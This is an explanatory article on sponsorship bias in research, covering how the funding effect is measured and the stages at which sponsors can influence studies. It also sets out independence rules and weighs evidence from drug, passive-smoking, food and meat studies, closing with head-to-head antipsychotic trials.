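# How sponsors bias research and which independence rules reduce it: from drug trials to AI risk

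## What the funding effect is and where a sponsor can influence research

The funding effect is the tendency of studies to favour their sponsor's interest more often than comparable studies with other sponsors do. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) includes an example involving two antidepressants. Wyeth brought out Effexor in 1993, and over the next decade and a half it paid for trials that compared the drug with Prozac, Eli Lilly's bestseller. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only 1 of the 3 with other funding. All 17 trials compared the same two drugs on the same standard outcomes, assigned patients to drugs at random, and kept patients and doctors from knowing who took which.

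Three trials are too few to rule out chance. If the funder made no difference and Effexor's 13 wins were spread at random among the 17 trials, the three outside trials would have included one win or none about 12% of the time. The case illustrates the funding effect, but showing that the effect is real requires evidence from many more products and studies.

A sponsor is whoever pays for a study or supplies what it needs. A drug company can sponsor a trial by donating pills, and an AI company can sponsor a safety test by giving an outside evaluator access to its model. Some sponsors are commercial and gain or lose money depending on the result. Others are mission-driven charities, campaign groups or public bodies that fund research to advance a cause or policy. Either kind can want a particular answer. In an essay for the James Lind Library, Tom Jefferson defines sponsorship bias as the distortion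 of a trial's design and reporting to favour the sponsor's aims, commercial or otherwise. He writes that most of the evidence concerns companies because the bias is harder to study in non-commercial trials.

The effect is also a property of groups of studies, so any single company-funded trial may be entirely right. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University policy scholar who wrote about conflicts of interest, said the effect holds "on a population scale", in remarks reported in *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*. Not every group of studies favors the sponsor's product. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pools 49 animal studies of these cholesterol drugs, and the 23 without industry money reported larger benefits than the 15 with some. One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to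 pay for human trials needs accurate results, because a false success in animals will cost it a great deal later.

### How researchers measure the effect

Researchers mostly measure the funding effect by counting how many trials in each group favour the product. If 60 of 100 company-funded trials do, and 40 of 100 other trials do, the risk ratio is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. ("Risk" comes from epidemiology and here means only the share of trials with a favourable result.) The odds ratio compares the odds in each group, which are the number of favourable trials divided by the number of unfavourable ones. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, for company-funded trials and 40 to 60, or 0.67, for the others, so the odds ratio is 2.25. For both measures, 1 means no difference. Anyone who reads the odds ratio as "2.25 times as often" will overestimate the gap, because company-funded trials favour the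 product only 1.5 times as often.

A confidence interval puts a range around such an estimate. If researchers drew many fresh samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For 60 out of 100 versus 40 out of 100, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.0. For 6 out of 10 versus 4 out of 10, the ratio is still 1.5, but the interval runs from 0.6 to 3.7, a range that includes both no effect and a reversed effect.

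A difference is usually called statistically significant if one at least as large would appear by chance less than 5% of the time when no real difference exists. For a ratio, this roughly means that the 95% interval excludes 1. Only the 100-trial comparison is significant, although both comparisons have the same ratio. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that there is no difference.

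Counting wins doesn't show how large each win was. Researchers often measure that size in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around their average. If half the patients in a trial improve by 6 points on a depression scale and half by 14, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 4. A rival drug with an average of 11 would be ahead by a quarter of a standard deviation. Measuring differences this way lets researchers compare trials that used different scales.

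Ratios also don't show how rare something is. A side effect that rises from 2 patients in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 has a risk ratio of 1.5 too, which is one reason to report the absolute figures alongside the ratio. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends reporting both.

### Three explanations

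A gap between company-funded studies and other studies may be due to bias, but the gap alone does not establish that. Krimsky's *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) traces the idea of a funding effect to comparisons of drug studies in the mid-1980s and observes that people often attribute the effect to bias.

Sponsored trials may produce more favourable results because sponsors back better products. A company that drops its weak candidates early will send mostly good ones into large trials, and honest trials of good drugs come out well. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* lists this as one of four possible explanations that Lexchin and colleagues proposed in 2003. To the extent that it is true, the favourable results are correct, and readers would be wrong to discount them because of who funded the trials.

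Alternatively, the sponsor biases the research by shaping how people design, analyse or report it. This need not be deliberate. *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (Krimsky, 2010) suggests that where a few funders dominate a field, the scientists they pay may not notice that their framing of the issues has shifted.

Finally, the sponsor may pick researchers who already agree with it, or whose methods happen to suit it. For example, ten laboratories might be studying whether a food additive does harm, five using a sensitive strain of rat and five a hardy one, all in good faith. If the manufacturer funds the five with hardy rats, those laboratories can publish more, train more students and look stronger in the next round of grants, though nobody has changed their methods or opinions. The philosophers Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), use medical history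 and formal models to argue that industry money can bias a research community "without corrupting any particular individual", provided that researchers' methods differ and the system rewards merit.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Oostrom finds that drug companies test more effective drugs and also choose weaker drugs to test them against, so a raw comparison of company trials with other trials combines the effect of better drugs with the effect of bias. The right policy depends largely on which explanation dominates. Better products need no remedy, while interference with a study calls for a rule at the stage where it happens. Selection of researchers is harder to address, because an inspector could check every study in the field and find nothing wrong with any of them.

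### The stages of influence

Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the points at which a sponsor can influence a study, from the framing of the question to the "spin" in the conclusion. A hypothetical company with a new sleeping pill can illustrate them.

The company first chooses a question. It pays for trials of the pill and for none on whether cutting out evening coffee works as well. Even if each trial is sound, doctors end up knowing a lot about the pill and little about the coffee. Something similar may happen in nutrition. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of the food-industry projects examined by Fabbri and colleagues dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food. In Food Politics' *Industry-funded research #4*, the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle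 writes that the influence usually appears in how the question is framed or the results are interpreted, rather than in how the study is conducted.

A company can also influence the result through its choice of dose and comparator, the treatment it tests its pill against. If it gives the rival pill at half the usual dose, its own pill will probably do better, and the trial report will describe that result accurately. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* cites a finding by Rochon and colleagues that when doses were unequal, the drug under study usually had the higher one. Companies can also avoid testing against a rival drug. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* covers 157 trials published in three leading medical journals between 2018 and 2020, and those with industry funding more often used a placebo or no comparator. Using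 a placebo can be legitimate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends placebo trials for new antidepressants, alongside trials against the current standard treatment. But a doctor choosing between two pills learns little from separate trials showing that each works better than a placebo.

The company has more freedom in choosing which outcomes to measure and report. It might choose how quickly patients fall asleep as its primary outcome, the one measure a trial names in advance as its main test, when patients care more about being alert the next day. Or it might measure ten things and decide afterwards which one counts. If the pill does nothing and the ten measures are unrelated, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference, in either direction. Reporting a different main measure from the one named in advance is called outcome switching.

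The choice of analysis can reverse a result even if nobody changes the data. Say 100 patients take the pill and 100 take a placebo. In the pill group, 20 feel ill and quit, and 48 of the remaining 80 sleep better. In the placebo group, nobody quits and 50 sleep better. If the company's statistician counts only the patients who finished, the improvement rate is 60% with the pill and 50% with the placebo. The pill's rate drops to 48%, below the placebo's, if the statistician counts everyone who started and treats those who quit as not improved.

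By the publication stage, the company has finished four trials. The pill succeeded in two, and the company publishes only those, so anyone who searches the journals finds only successes. This is selective publication, and as with the choice of question, no single paper reveals it. Bravo and Elliott's *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility* therefore treats influence on individual studies separately from influence on the literature as a whole.

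The last place a sponsor can influence a study is the wording of its conclusion. For example, an abstract might describe a pill that adds eight minutes of sleep as "an effective new treatment for insomnia". Evidence on whether sponsors influence the wording is mixed. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* pooled six papers and found less agreement between results and conclusions in industry-sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* pooled seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found a risk ratio of 1.08 for spin in industry studies (interval 0.87 to 1.34), which is compatible with either no difference or a moderate one. The two reviews measured slightly different things, and neither settles whether sponsorship affects how conclusions are worded.

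Hardly any of this requires fraud. The sleeping-pill company has falsified no data, and respectable researchers would defend several of its choices. Ordinary quality checks also miss much of it, because a trial can be very well run and still test a drug against a weak comparator. Cochrane found no difference between industry and other studies in how well they randomised patients or followed them up, and industry studies more often reported satisfactory blinding.

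### The main firewalls

An independence firewall is a rule that prevents a sponsor from controlling one or more stages of the research. Disclosure is weaker because it leaves the sponsor's control in place, but policy-makers usually try it first.

| Rule | What it requires | Stage it guards |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Authors name their sponsors and financial interests | None directly; readers can discount what they read |
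| Trial registration | Researchers enter the trial and its planned outcomes in a public register before the first patient enrols | Outcomes; also publication, since a missing trial becomes visible |
| Results reporting | Whoever runs the trial posts its results by a deadline, whatever they show | Publication |
| Independent statistical analysis | A statistician whom the sponsor does not employ analyses the raw data | Analysis |
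| Guaranteed publication rights | The contract lets researchers publish without the sponsor's consent | Publication and wording |
| Pooled money | Sponsors pay into a common fund, and an independent board awards the grants | Choice of researcher, and the question and design if the board sets them |
| Wholly separate funding | Only parties with no stake in the result pay | Every stage |

The rules in this table protect least against a sponsor's choice of a weak comparator. Registration can put that choice on public record, but only the last two rules take it away from the sponsor.

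Disclosure has spread fastest. Krimsky reports that the share of science and medical journals requiring authors to declare conflicts of interest rose from 16% to about 85% in roughly a decade. He doubts that this removes much bias, and says that transparency merely turns "secrecy of bias" into "openness of bias". He compares it to a judge who announces, before passing sentence, that he owns a share in the private prison where the defendant will go. The announcement would not remove the judge's conflict of interest. More detailed disclosure can at least show readers where to look for bias. In *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial plans, Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to explain their choice of comparator and to state what authority the sponsor has over design, conduct, analysis and reporting, but they do not forbid the sponsor from having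 that authority.

Sponsors can use research contracts to control whether results are published. A company funded Betty Dong, of the University of California at San Francisco, to compare a brand-name drug with its generic version, and she found that the two were equivalent. Her contract gave the company control over publication. Krimsky recounts that she withdrew the paper under threat of a lawsuit, and without her university's support, after the medical journal *JAMA* had reviewed and typeset it. Social Science Space's *The Perils of Industry Funded Research* (2019) describes a junior academic in a similar position under a contract her supervisor had signed. Publication rights for academics don't help when a company hires a private research firm instead. Bayer hired one to study its surgical drug Trasylol and withheld the unfavourable results. The FDA learned of the trial anyway and warned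 that the drug might raise the risk of death, kidney damage and stroke.

The most far-reaching rules govern the money itself. In 2009 Rothman and colleagues proposed that companies that want to fund research through professional medical associations should pay into a central repository, with no say over which project the money supports. The statistician Donald Mainland had gone further in 1968, when he suggested to the US Congress that producers should no longer evaluate their own drugs once animal safety tests were complete. Strict separation can be hard to maintain. In 1996 the *New England Journal of Medicine* barred authors with a financial interest in a product from writing editorials and reviews about it, but it relaxed the ban in 2002 because its editors could not find enough eligible experts.

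Holman and Bruner argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with further restrictions. This could happen with the rat laboratories, for example, if a neutral board awarded grants based on past output. The board would favour the five laboratories with hardy rats, whose output the manufacturer paid for.

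## Comparisons across published studies of drugs, tobacco and food

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of comparisons between industry-funded studies and others. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these researchers often approach the comparison like a medical trial, with industry money as the treatment and the soundness of the literature as the outcome. The analogy is imperfect because the money is not assigned at random. Company-funded studies may also differ from the rest in the products tested, the research questions and the countries where they originate.

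### Drugs and medical devices

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has pooled these comparisons for drugs and devices. The 2017 edition of its review added 27 papers to the 48 in the previous edition. Each of the 75 papers is itself a comparison of industry-sponsored studies with others, and together they cover more than 8,000 trials. Cochrane could pool only some of the papers for each question:

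| What the papers compared | Risk ratio, industry against other (95% interval) | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable harms results | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Results and conclusions agree | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

Efficacy results are what a study measured about whether the product works, and conclusions are what its authors wrote about it. The ratio for conclusions is 1.34, so if 50% of studies without industry money reach a favourable conclusion, 67% of industry-sponsored studies do, with an interval from about 60% to 76%. If 30% of studies without industry money did, the industry figure would be 40%.

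About a quarter of the favourable conclusions in industry-sponsored studies are surplus (0.34 divided by 1.34), meaning they would disappear if those studies favoured the product only as often as other studies do. This share is the same whatever the rate of favourable conclusions in the other studies. The surplus conclusions need not be wrong, since the sponsors may have had better products. Even if all of them were wrong, a reader who dismissed every favourable industry study would reject three ordinary conclusions for each surplus one.

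Cochrane graded its own evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. On its scale, "moderate" means the true figure is probably close to the estimate, and "low" means it may be substantially different. The ratio for conclusions, 1.34, is larger than the ratio for efficacy results but rests on weaker evidence. Four papers are too few to support the review summary's description of the harms results as "similar". The interval is compatible with sponsored studies reporting favourable harms results anywhere from a third less often than other studies to almost three times as often.

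The lower agreement between results and conclusions suggests that some sponsored studies drew stronger conclusions than their data supported. If results and conclusions matched in 90% of the other studies, a ratio of 0.83 would mean that they matched in about 75% of the sponsored ones. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for family doctors of the Cochrane review's previous edition, gives the example of corticosteroids, which industry-sponsored studies were more likely to declare safe. The finding is fragile, though. The previous edition had five papers on this point instead of six, and the confidence interval, 0.70 to 1.01, just included no difference. The efficacy estimate has been steadier, at 1.32 in 2012 and 1.27 in 2017.

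### Why quality checks miss the gap

Cochrane found that sponsored trials scored no worse than other trials on randomisation, follow-up and blinding. It also found no difference in how researchers concealed patients' group assignments or selected outcomes to report. If careless or dishonest methods had produced the favourable results, the sponsored trials should have scored worse. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias which standard "risk of bias" assessments cannot explain.

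Part of the answer is that these assessments cover whether a trial answered its own question fairly, but not whether it was the right question or whether the authors interpreted the answer sensibly. *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne, 2013) uses the painkiller Vioxx as an example. Its maker, Merck, funded a trial called VIGOR that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcer complications but five times as many heart attacks (interval 1.7 to 14.5). The authors published both findings in 2000 and wrote that the difference in heart attacks was consistent with naproxen protecting the heart. Eleven of the 13 principal authors had financial ties to Merck, and the other two worked there.

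Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial showed a higher cardiovascular risk. By then, an estimated 80 million people had taken the drug. A pooled analysis in 2006 found that Vioxx and similar drugs moderately raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. High doses of two older painkillers, ibuprofen and diclofenac, also raised the risk, but high doses of naproxen did not. Someone rating VIGOR in 2000 could have passed it on randomisation and blinding and still missed the real problem, which was how its authors interpreted a fivefold difference. Sterne also thinks Merck's interests probably influenced the choice of comparator.

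Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review, argued in a 2013 editorial that the risk-of-bias tool should include funding source as a standard item, because funding fits the definition of a bias and researchers have measured its effect. She said her opponents assumed that reviewers could identify every mechanism of bias and measure each one perfectly. Four years later, Medical Xpress reported that she still saw no validated way to detect what she called "subtle but systematic biases".

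Sterne agreed that conflicts of interest are a huge problem but opposed marking down individual trials for them. He argued that skilled professionals usually run industry trials to detailed written procedures, and that there is little evidence that these trials use worse methods or involve more fraud. In his view, the bias comes mostly from unpublished trials, unreported outcomes and the choice of comparator. With the flu drug Tamiflu, for instance, he saw little sense in rating the published trials as biased when the bias was in the pooled analysis, which almost certainly left out negative trials.

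He wanted reviewers to report conflicts of interest routinely, search harder for missing evidence when a company had supplied most of the data, and rate reporting bias for the whole pool of trials. To address weak comparators, he proposed network meta-analysis, which uses chains of trials to compare drugs that nobody has tested against each other. For example, a trial of drug A against a placebo and a trial of drug B against a placebo together give an indirect comparison of A with B.

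Bero is more convincing that the tool is missing something, and the 2017 review strengthened her position, but Sterne is more convincing about what a funding item would accomplish. When manufacturers have paid for every trial of a new drug, as they often do, the item would mark all the trials as suspect and wouldn't help a reviewer choose between them. But his remedies depend on trial plans and regulators' files that reviewers often can't get. Without them, the sponsor's name may be the only warning reviewers have. Many readers already take it into account. In a 2012 experiment, Kesselheim and colleagues gave doctors summaries of made-up trials that were identical except for the stated funder, and the doctors rated the methods lower when the funder was a drug company.

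### Newer studies of medical trials

*Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,533 trials that three leading medical journals published between 2015 and 2019. The primary outcome was positive in 82% of the industry-funded trials and 54% of the others, a risk ratio of about 1.5. Industry-funded trials were also more often double-blind, and their sponsors posted results on a public register for 78% of them, compared with 41% for the other trials. Hughes and colleagues conclude that readers should judge a trial by its rigour and ignore who funded it.

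That advice is hard to reconcile with the Cochrane review, because this kind of rigour doesn't explain the gap. One apparent strength of industry-funded trials is also ambiguous. They more often used a placebo, which helps with blinding, but Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that companies have little incentive to test against an existing drug, even where doctors would learn more from that comparison.

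Cochrane also found 19 papers on the size of the benefit, but could not combine them. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) measured the benefit in 509 trials from the same three journals. Patients' odds of doing well were 1.92 times as high on the new treatment as in the control group in trials with only for-profit funding, and 1.32 times as high in trials with only non-profit funding. If half of the control patients do well, then 66% of treated patients do well in the for-profit trials and 57% in the non-profit ones.

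Most of the difference came from drug trials that used surrogate endpoints, measures such as a blood test or a scan that stand in for how patients feel or whether they survive. In these trials, the odds ratio was 4.10 with for-profit funding and 1.66 with non-profit funding. Drug trials that measured clinical outcomes, such as death or stroke, showed no difference between funders. A drug can improve a blood test result without lengthening anyone's life, so a doctor has more reason to worry about a company trial that reports only the blood test. However, the trials covered very different diseases and treatments, and the surrogate figures are imprecise (the interval for 4.10 runs from 2.64 to 6.37).

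The two studies also sorted trials differently, though neither method is wrong. If a company donated pills but no money, Hughes and colleagues counted the trial as independent, while Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado counted it as industry-funded.

Industry involvement is especially common in the most cited clinical trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 of them. Industry helped fund 68%, company employees co-authored 59%, and company analysts worked on 47%, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*. The industry-sponsored trials typically reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor, though the researchers say this doesn't necessarily prove bias. Readers often rely on a company's own analysis, and few of the 600 trials had data and code readily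 available to check it.

Some studies of a single field find no funding effect. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Guimarães, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 178 hand-surgery trials from five journals. The primary outcome was favourable in 15 of the 32 industry-funded trials (47%), 15 of the 44 with other funding (34%) and 38 of the 102 with no funding (37%). The differences were not statistically significant.

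But if the last two groups are combined, the rates are 47% and 36%, for a risk ratio of 1.29 with an interval from about 0.8 to 2.0. That estimate is almost identical to Cochrane's 1.27 for efficacy results. The hand-surgery review is compatible with both no funding effect and the usual one, because 32 industry-funded trials are too few to tell them apart. Reliably detecting a gap of this size would take more than 300 trials in each group.

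The same caution applies to surgery in general. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a study of abdominal surgery, lists 11 earlier comparisons in surgical fields. Five found an association with sponsorship and six did not. This count is not very informative if many of the studies were small. Also, only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, and neither found an association, so the evidence for an association in surgery is weaker than the count of five suggests.

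Kakazu, Assis and colleagues (2025), in *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy*, studied trials of apps and websites that treat insomnia. They scored each trial from 0 (no tie to the developer) to 4 (all authors worked for the developer). The scores did not correlate significantly with how much patients' insomnia improved. This sample was also small, with 28 comparisons, of which 12 had any tie to a developer. Unlike Cochrane, Kakazu and colleagues found that trials with ties scored lower on quality. This might be because drug companies have decades of practice in running trials for regulators and most makers of sleep apps don't.

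### Reviews of passive smoking

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found a much larger gap in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They collected 106 review articles, which summarise existing research. Of the 31 with authors affiliated with the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) reached that conclusion.

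Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed. Industry affiliation was the only factor that predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. The confidence interval is very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two of the affiliated reviews found harm. The percentage of reviews that denied harm was about seven times as high among affiliated authors as among the others.

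A better product might explain such a result for drugs, but it can't here, since everyone was reviewing research on the same smoke. The remaining explanations are that the industry's money changed what authors wrote, or that the industry sought out authors who already doubted the harm. The published articles would look the same either way, so the companies' internal documents, which became public through lawsuits, are better evidence of which happened.

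### Food and drink

Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007) examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*. The articles were published from 1999 to 2003 and included experiments, observational studies and reviews. Katan (2007) notes in a commentary on the results, *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, that industry alone had paid for 24 of the articles and that 52 declared no industry support. The odds of a favourable conclusion were four to eight times higher with industry funding.

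The pattern is clearest in the experiments. None of the 16 funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, while 7 of the other 19 did. If the seven unfavourable results had been distributed at random among the 35 experiments, the chance of all seven falling outside the industry-only group would have been less than 1%.

*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) compared systematic reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain. Of the six reviews with food-industry ties, five (83%) reached conclusions that suited the industry, though six reviews is a small sample.

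*Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) identified 12 papers that compared industry-sponsored nutrition studies with others. The pooled risk ratio for favourable conclusions was 1.31, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.72, so the result is not statistically significant. The estimate is less precise than Cochrane's 1.34 but nearly the same size, so it does not show that food companies influence research less than drug companies do.

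*Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest on the effect of unprocessed red meat on cardiovascular disease risk* (López-Moreno and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 clinical trials. Of the 29 with meat-industry ties, 6 reported favourable effects of red meat on cardiovascular risk, 23 reported neutral effects and none reported harm. Of the 15 independent trials, 11 reported unfavourable effects and 4 reported neutral ones.

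These trials may have tested different substitutions for beef. An unbiased trial could find no change in cholesterol when chicken replaces beef, even if another finds a change when beans replace it. *Beef Consumption and Cardiovascular Disease Risk Factors*, which pooled the measured effects from randomised trials instead of counting the trials' conclusions, found no difference by funding source. Of the beef-industry trials, 71% had a low risk of bias, compared with 40% of the others. Comparing a modest number of trials by funder can easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't refute López-Moreno and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that every neutral result from an industry trial is distorted.

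The larger meat review, *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026), covers 500 studies of any design from 2014 to 2023. The reviewers classified each study's conclusion before checking who had funded it. An industry tie could be funding, a declared conflict of interest or an author who worked for the industry. Conclusions favoured meat in 54 of the 78 studies with a tie (69%) and 28 of the 323 without one (9%). The 54 included all 16 studies with an industry-affiliated author. Of the 99 studies with unclear ties, 23% favoured meat.

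After adjusting for study design and quality scores, Teimouri and colleagues report an odds ratio of 16.4, with an interval from 7.5 to 35.8. In percentage terms, studies with ties favoured meat about eight times as often as those without, which is still a very large gap but not the "16 times more likely" in their summary. The adjustment was fairly crude. It separated experiments from observational studies and systematic reviews, but not studies of cancer over decades from studies of nutrient levels over weeks. It also did not account for country, although 62% of the studies with ties had lead authors in the United States, compared with 14% of those without.

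Disclosure in these studies was patchy. Of the 63 that declared meat-industry funding, only 33 also declared a conflict of interest, and 3 reported that the sponsor had taken an active part in the design or analysis. Undisclosed funding also blurs comparisons between sponsored and independent studies, because sponsored studies can be counted as independent. Teimouri and colleagues put unclear cases in a separate category. A 2016 study of artificial sweeteners, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, repeated its analysis without the reviews that disclosed no funding source.

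### Why the gap differs so much between fields

The studies that found risk ratios of 1.3 for drugs and 8 for meat differ in several ways, so the gap between the ratios is not reliable evidence that the meat industry distorts research far more.

| Studies compared | Favourable with industry ties | Favourable without | Risk ratio | Odds ratio, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-surgery trials (Guimarães and colleagues) | 47% | 36% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
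| Trials in three leading journals (Hughes and colleagues) | 82% | 54% | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Reviews of passive smoking (Barnes and Bero) | 94% | 13% | 7 | 94 |
| Studies of meat and health (Teimouri and colleagues) | 69% | 9% | 8 | 24 |

Some of the spread comes from how the ratios are calculated. Food and tobacco researchers often report odds ratios, which make the gap look larger than risk ratios do. Risk ratios are also limited by how often independent studies get favourable results. If 54% of independent trials succeed, the risk ratio can't exceed 1.85 even if every company trial succeeds, but if only 9% of independent studies are favourable, it can reach 11.

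What counts as a favourable result also varies by field. A drug company needs to show that its product does something, so a trial that finds no effect is a failure. A meat or tobacco company is usually defending a product suspected of causing harm, so it benefits when a study finds no effect. Teimouri and colleagues explicitly count "the absence of expected adverse human health effects" as favourable. A study too small or too short to detect anything therefore helps a meat producer but hurts a drug company, which makes it much easier for a sponsor defending its product to get the result it wants without tampering with the data.

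The type of study also matters. A drug trial normally names its primary outcome in advance, and a regulator may inspect the data afterwards. A review's author decides which studies to include, which to stress and how much doubt to express. Barnes and Bero looked only at reviews, and the meat papers are mostly observational studies and reviews. The researchers who wrote these papers and reviews had more room for judgement than those who ran the trials in Cochrane's pool.

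Independent researchers choose their subjects too. In medicine, companies and public funders both tend to test treatments that they hope will work. In nutrition, independent teams often study meat because they suspect it is linked to disease, while trade associations fund work on meat as a source of protein or iron. Both may be right about what they studied. Some of the eightfold gap could reflect this difference in the questions studied, which would still mislead anyone who counted the published conclusions and went with the majority.

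### Better products, weaker comparators or missing trials

The main limitation of the drug comparisons is that they can't show what causes the gap between company and public trials, which could arise even if every trial were run honestly. Suppose that a trial has a 90% chance of success if the drug is better than its comparator, and a 5% chance if it is no better. If 80% of the drugs in company trials are better than their comparators, and 50% of those in public trials are, then about 73% of company trials and 48% of public ones will succeed. The risk ratio is about 1.5, the same as in the study of three leading journals.

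Those figures have at least two possible explanations. Companies may have dropped their weak drugs early, so that 80% of the ones they bring to large trials are better than existing treatments. Or companies and public funders may be testing equally good drugs, of which 80% beat a placebo and 50% beat the best existing treatment, but companies compare theirs with a placebo and public funders compare theirs with the best existing treatment. Only the first explanation would justify taking the companies' success rate at face value.

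Leaving trials unpublished could produce the same numbers. A company whose trials succeed 48% of the time, like the public ones, would show a 73% success rate in the journals if it published every success and only one in three failures. Hughes and colleagues mention publication bias, better products and placebo comparators as possible reasons for the gap, but they could not test for publication bias because they had only published trials. Telling these explanations apart requires comparisons that hold the drug constant and records of unpublished trials.

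## The same drugs tested under different sponsors

Suppose the makers of drugs A and B each pay for a trial comparing the two. If A is better, both trials should tend to favour it. If each trial instead favours its sponsor's drug, a better product or a weaker comparator can't explain the difference, because both trials compare the same two drugs. The companies may have chosen different doses or patients, analysed the results differently, or left some trials unpublished.

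### Rival antipsychotics

Trials of two schizophrenia drugs funded by Eli Lilly and Janssen came close to this pattern. Gulf News' *Are drug studies fudged?* reports that Lilly's Zyprexa (olanzapine) did better than Janssen's Risperdal (risperidone) in all five trials that Lilly funded, but Risperdal did better in three of the four that Janssen funded. If Zyprexa won the other Janssen trial, it won six of the nine trials. If funding made no difference, there was about a 5% chance that those six wins would include all five Lilly trials.

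The counts come from a larger analysis by Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. They masked the drug names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials comparing newer antipsychotics, then asked two physicians, who didn't know the funders, which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 and never disagreed about the winner.

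The physicians' scale behind the 90% figure had no score for a tie, so an abstract that called the drugs about equal but mentioned a minor advantage of the sponsor's drug counted as a win. The figure could also be high without any bias if companies mostly tested their drugs against rivals they expected to beat. Reversals within the same pair of drugs are harder to explain without bias. The conflicting results can't all be right, and the drugs don't rank in a circle as the earlier paper's title suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies and found olanzapine ahead of risperidone and both ahead of quetiapine.

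Heres and colleagues read the full reports and found that companies often gave the rival drug a questionable dose. Janssen's trials of its own drug, risperidone, used 2 to 6 mg a day, while competitors' trials consistently used more. Some allowed up to 12 mg, although studies in the mid-1990s had found that doses above 8 mg added side effects without adding benefit. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg and so excluded its most effective dose, 20 mg. Heres and colleagues stress that they can't prove these choices changed any result. Only repeating a trial without the flaw would test that. They thought most of the problems were subtle and saw no deliberate attempt to mislead. One inexpensive remedy they suggest is to ask the rival manufacturer what dose it recommends.

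Publicly funded trials also face disputes about dose. Olanzapine also did relatively well in CATIE, a US government-funded trial of several of these drugs, and MDedge's *CATIE’s surprises* reports that some critics attributed this to its higher dosing.

### How companies set up head-to-head trials

Rival companies rarely run a trial together, although doing so would give each a reason to insist on a fair dose for its own drug. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, examined 319 trials that compared active treatments. Companies funded 182 of these trials, which enrolled 82% of all the patients. Only 23 of the 182 had two industry sponsors, and only 3 compared rival companies' products with both companies involved. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* covers 577 trials involving 15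 large companies. In 67% of those trials, all the treatments compared belonged to the same company.

The companies in Flacco and colleagues' sample also used noninferiority designs more often. These trials are designed to show that a drug is not worse than its comparator by more than a set margin, so the result depends heavily on the margin chosen. Heres and colleagues criticised two trials in which the company could claim equivalence if its drug achieved just over 60% of the rival's benefit. Flacco and colleagues found that 55 of the 57 industry-funded trials with noninferiority or equivalence designs got favourable results.

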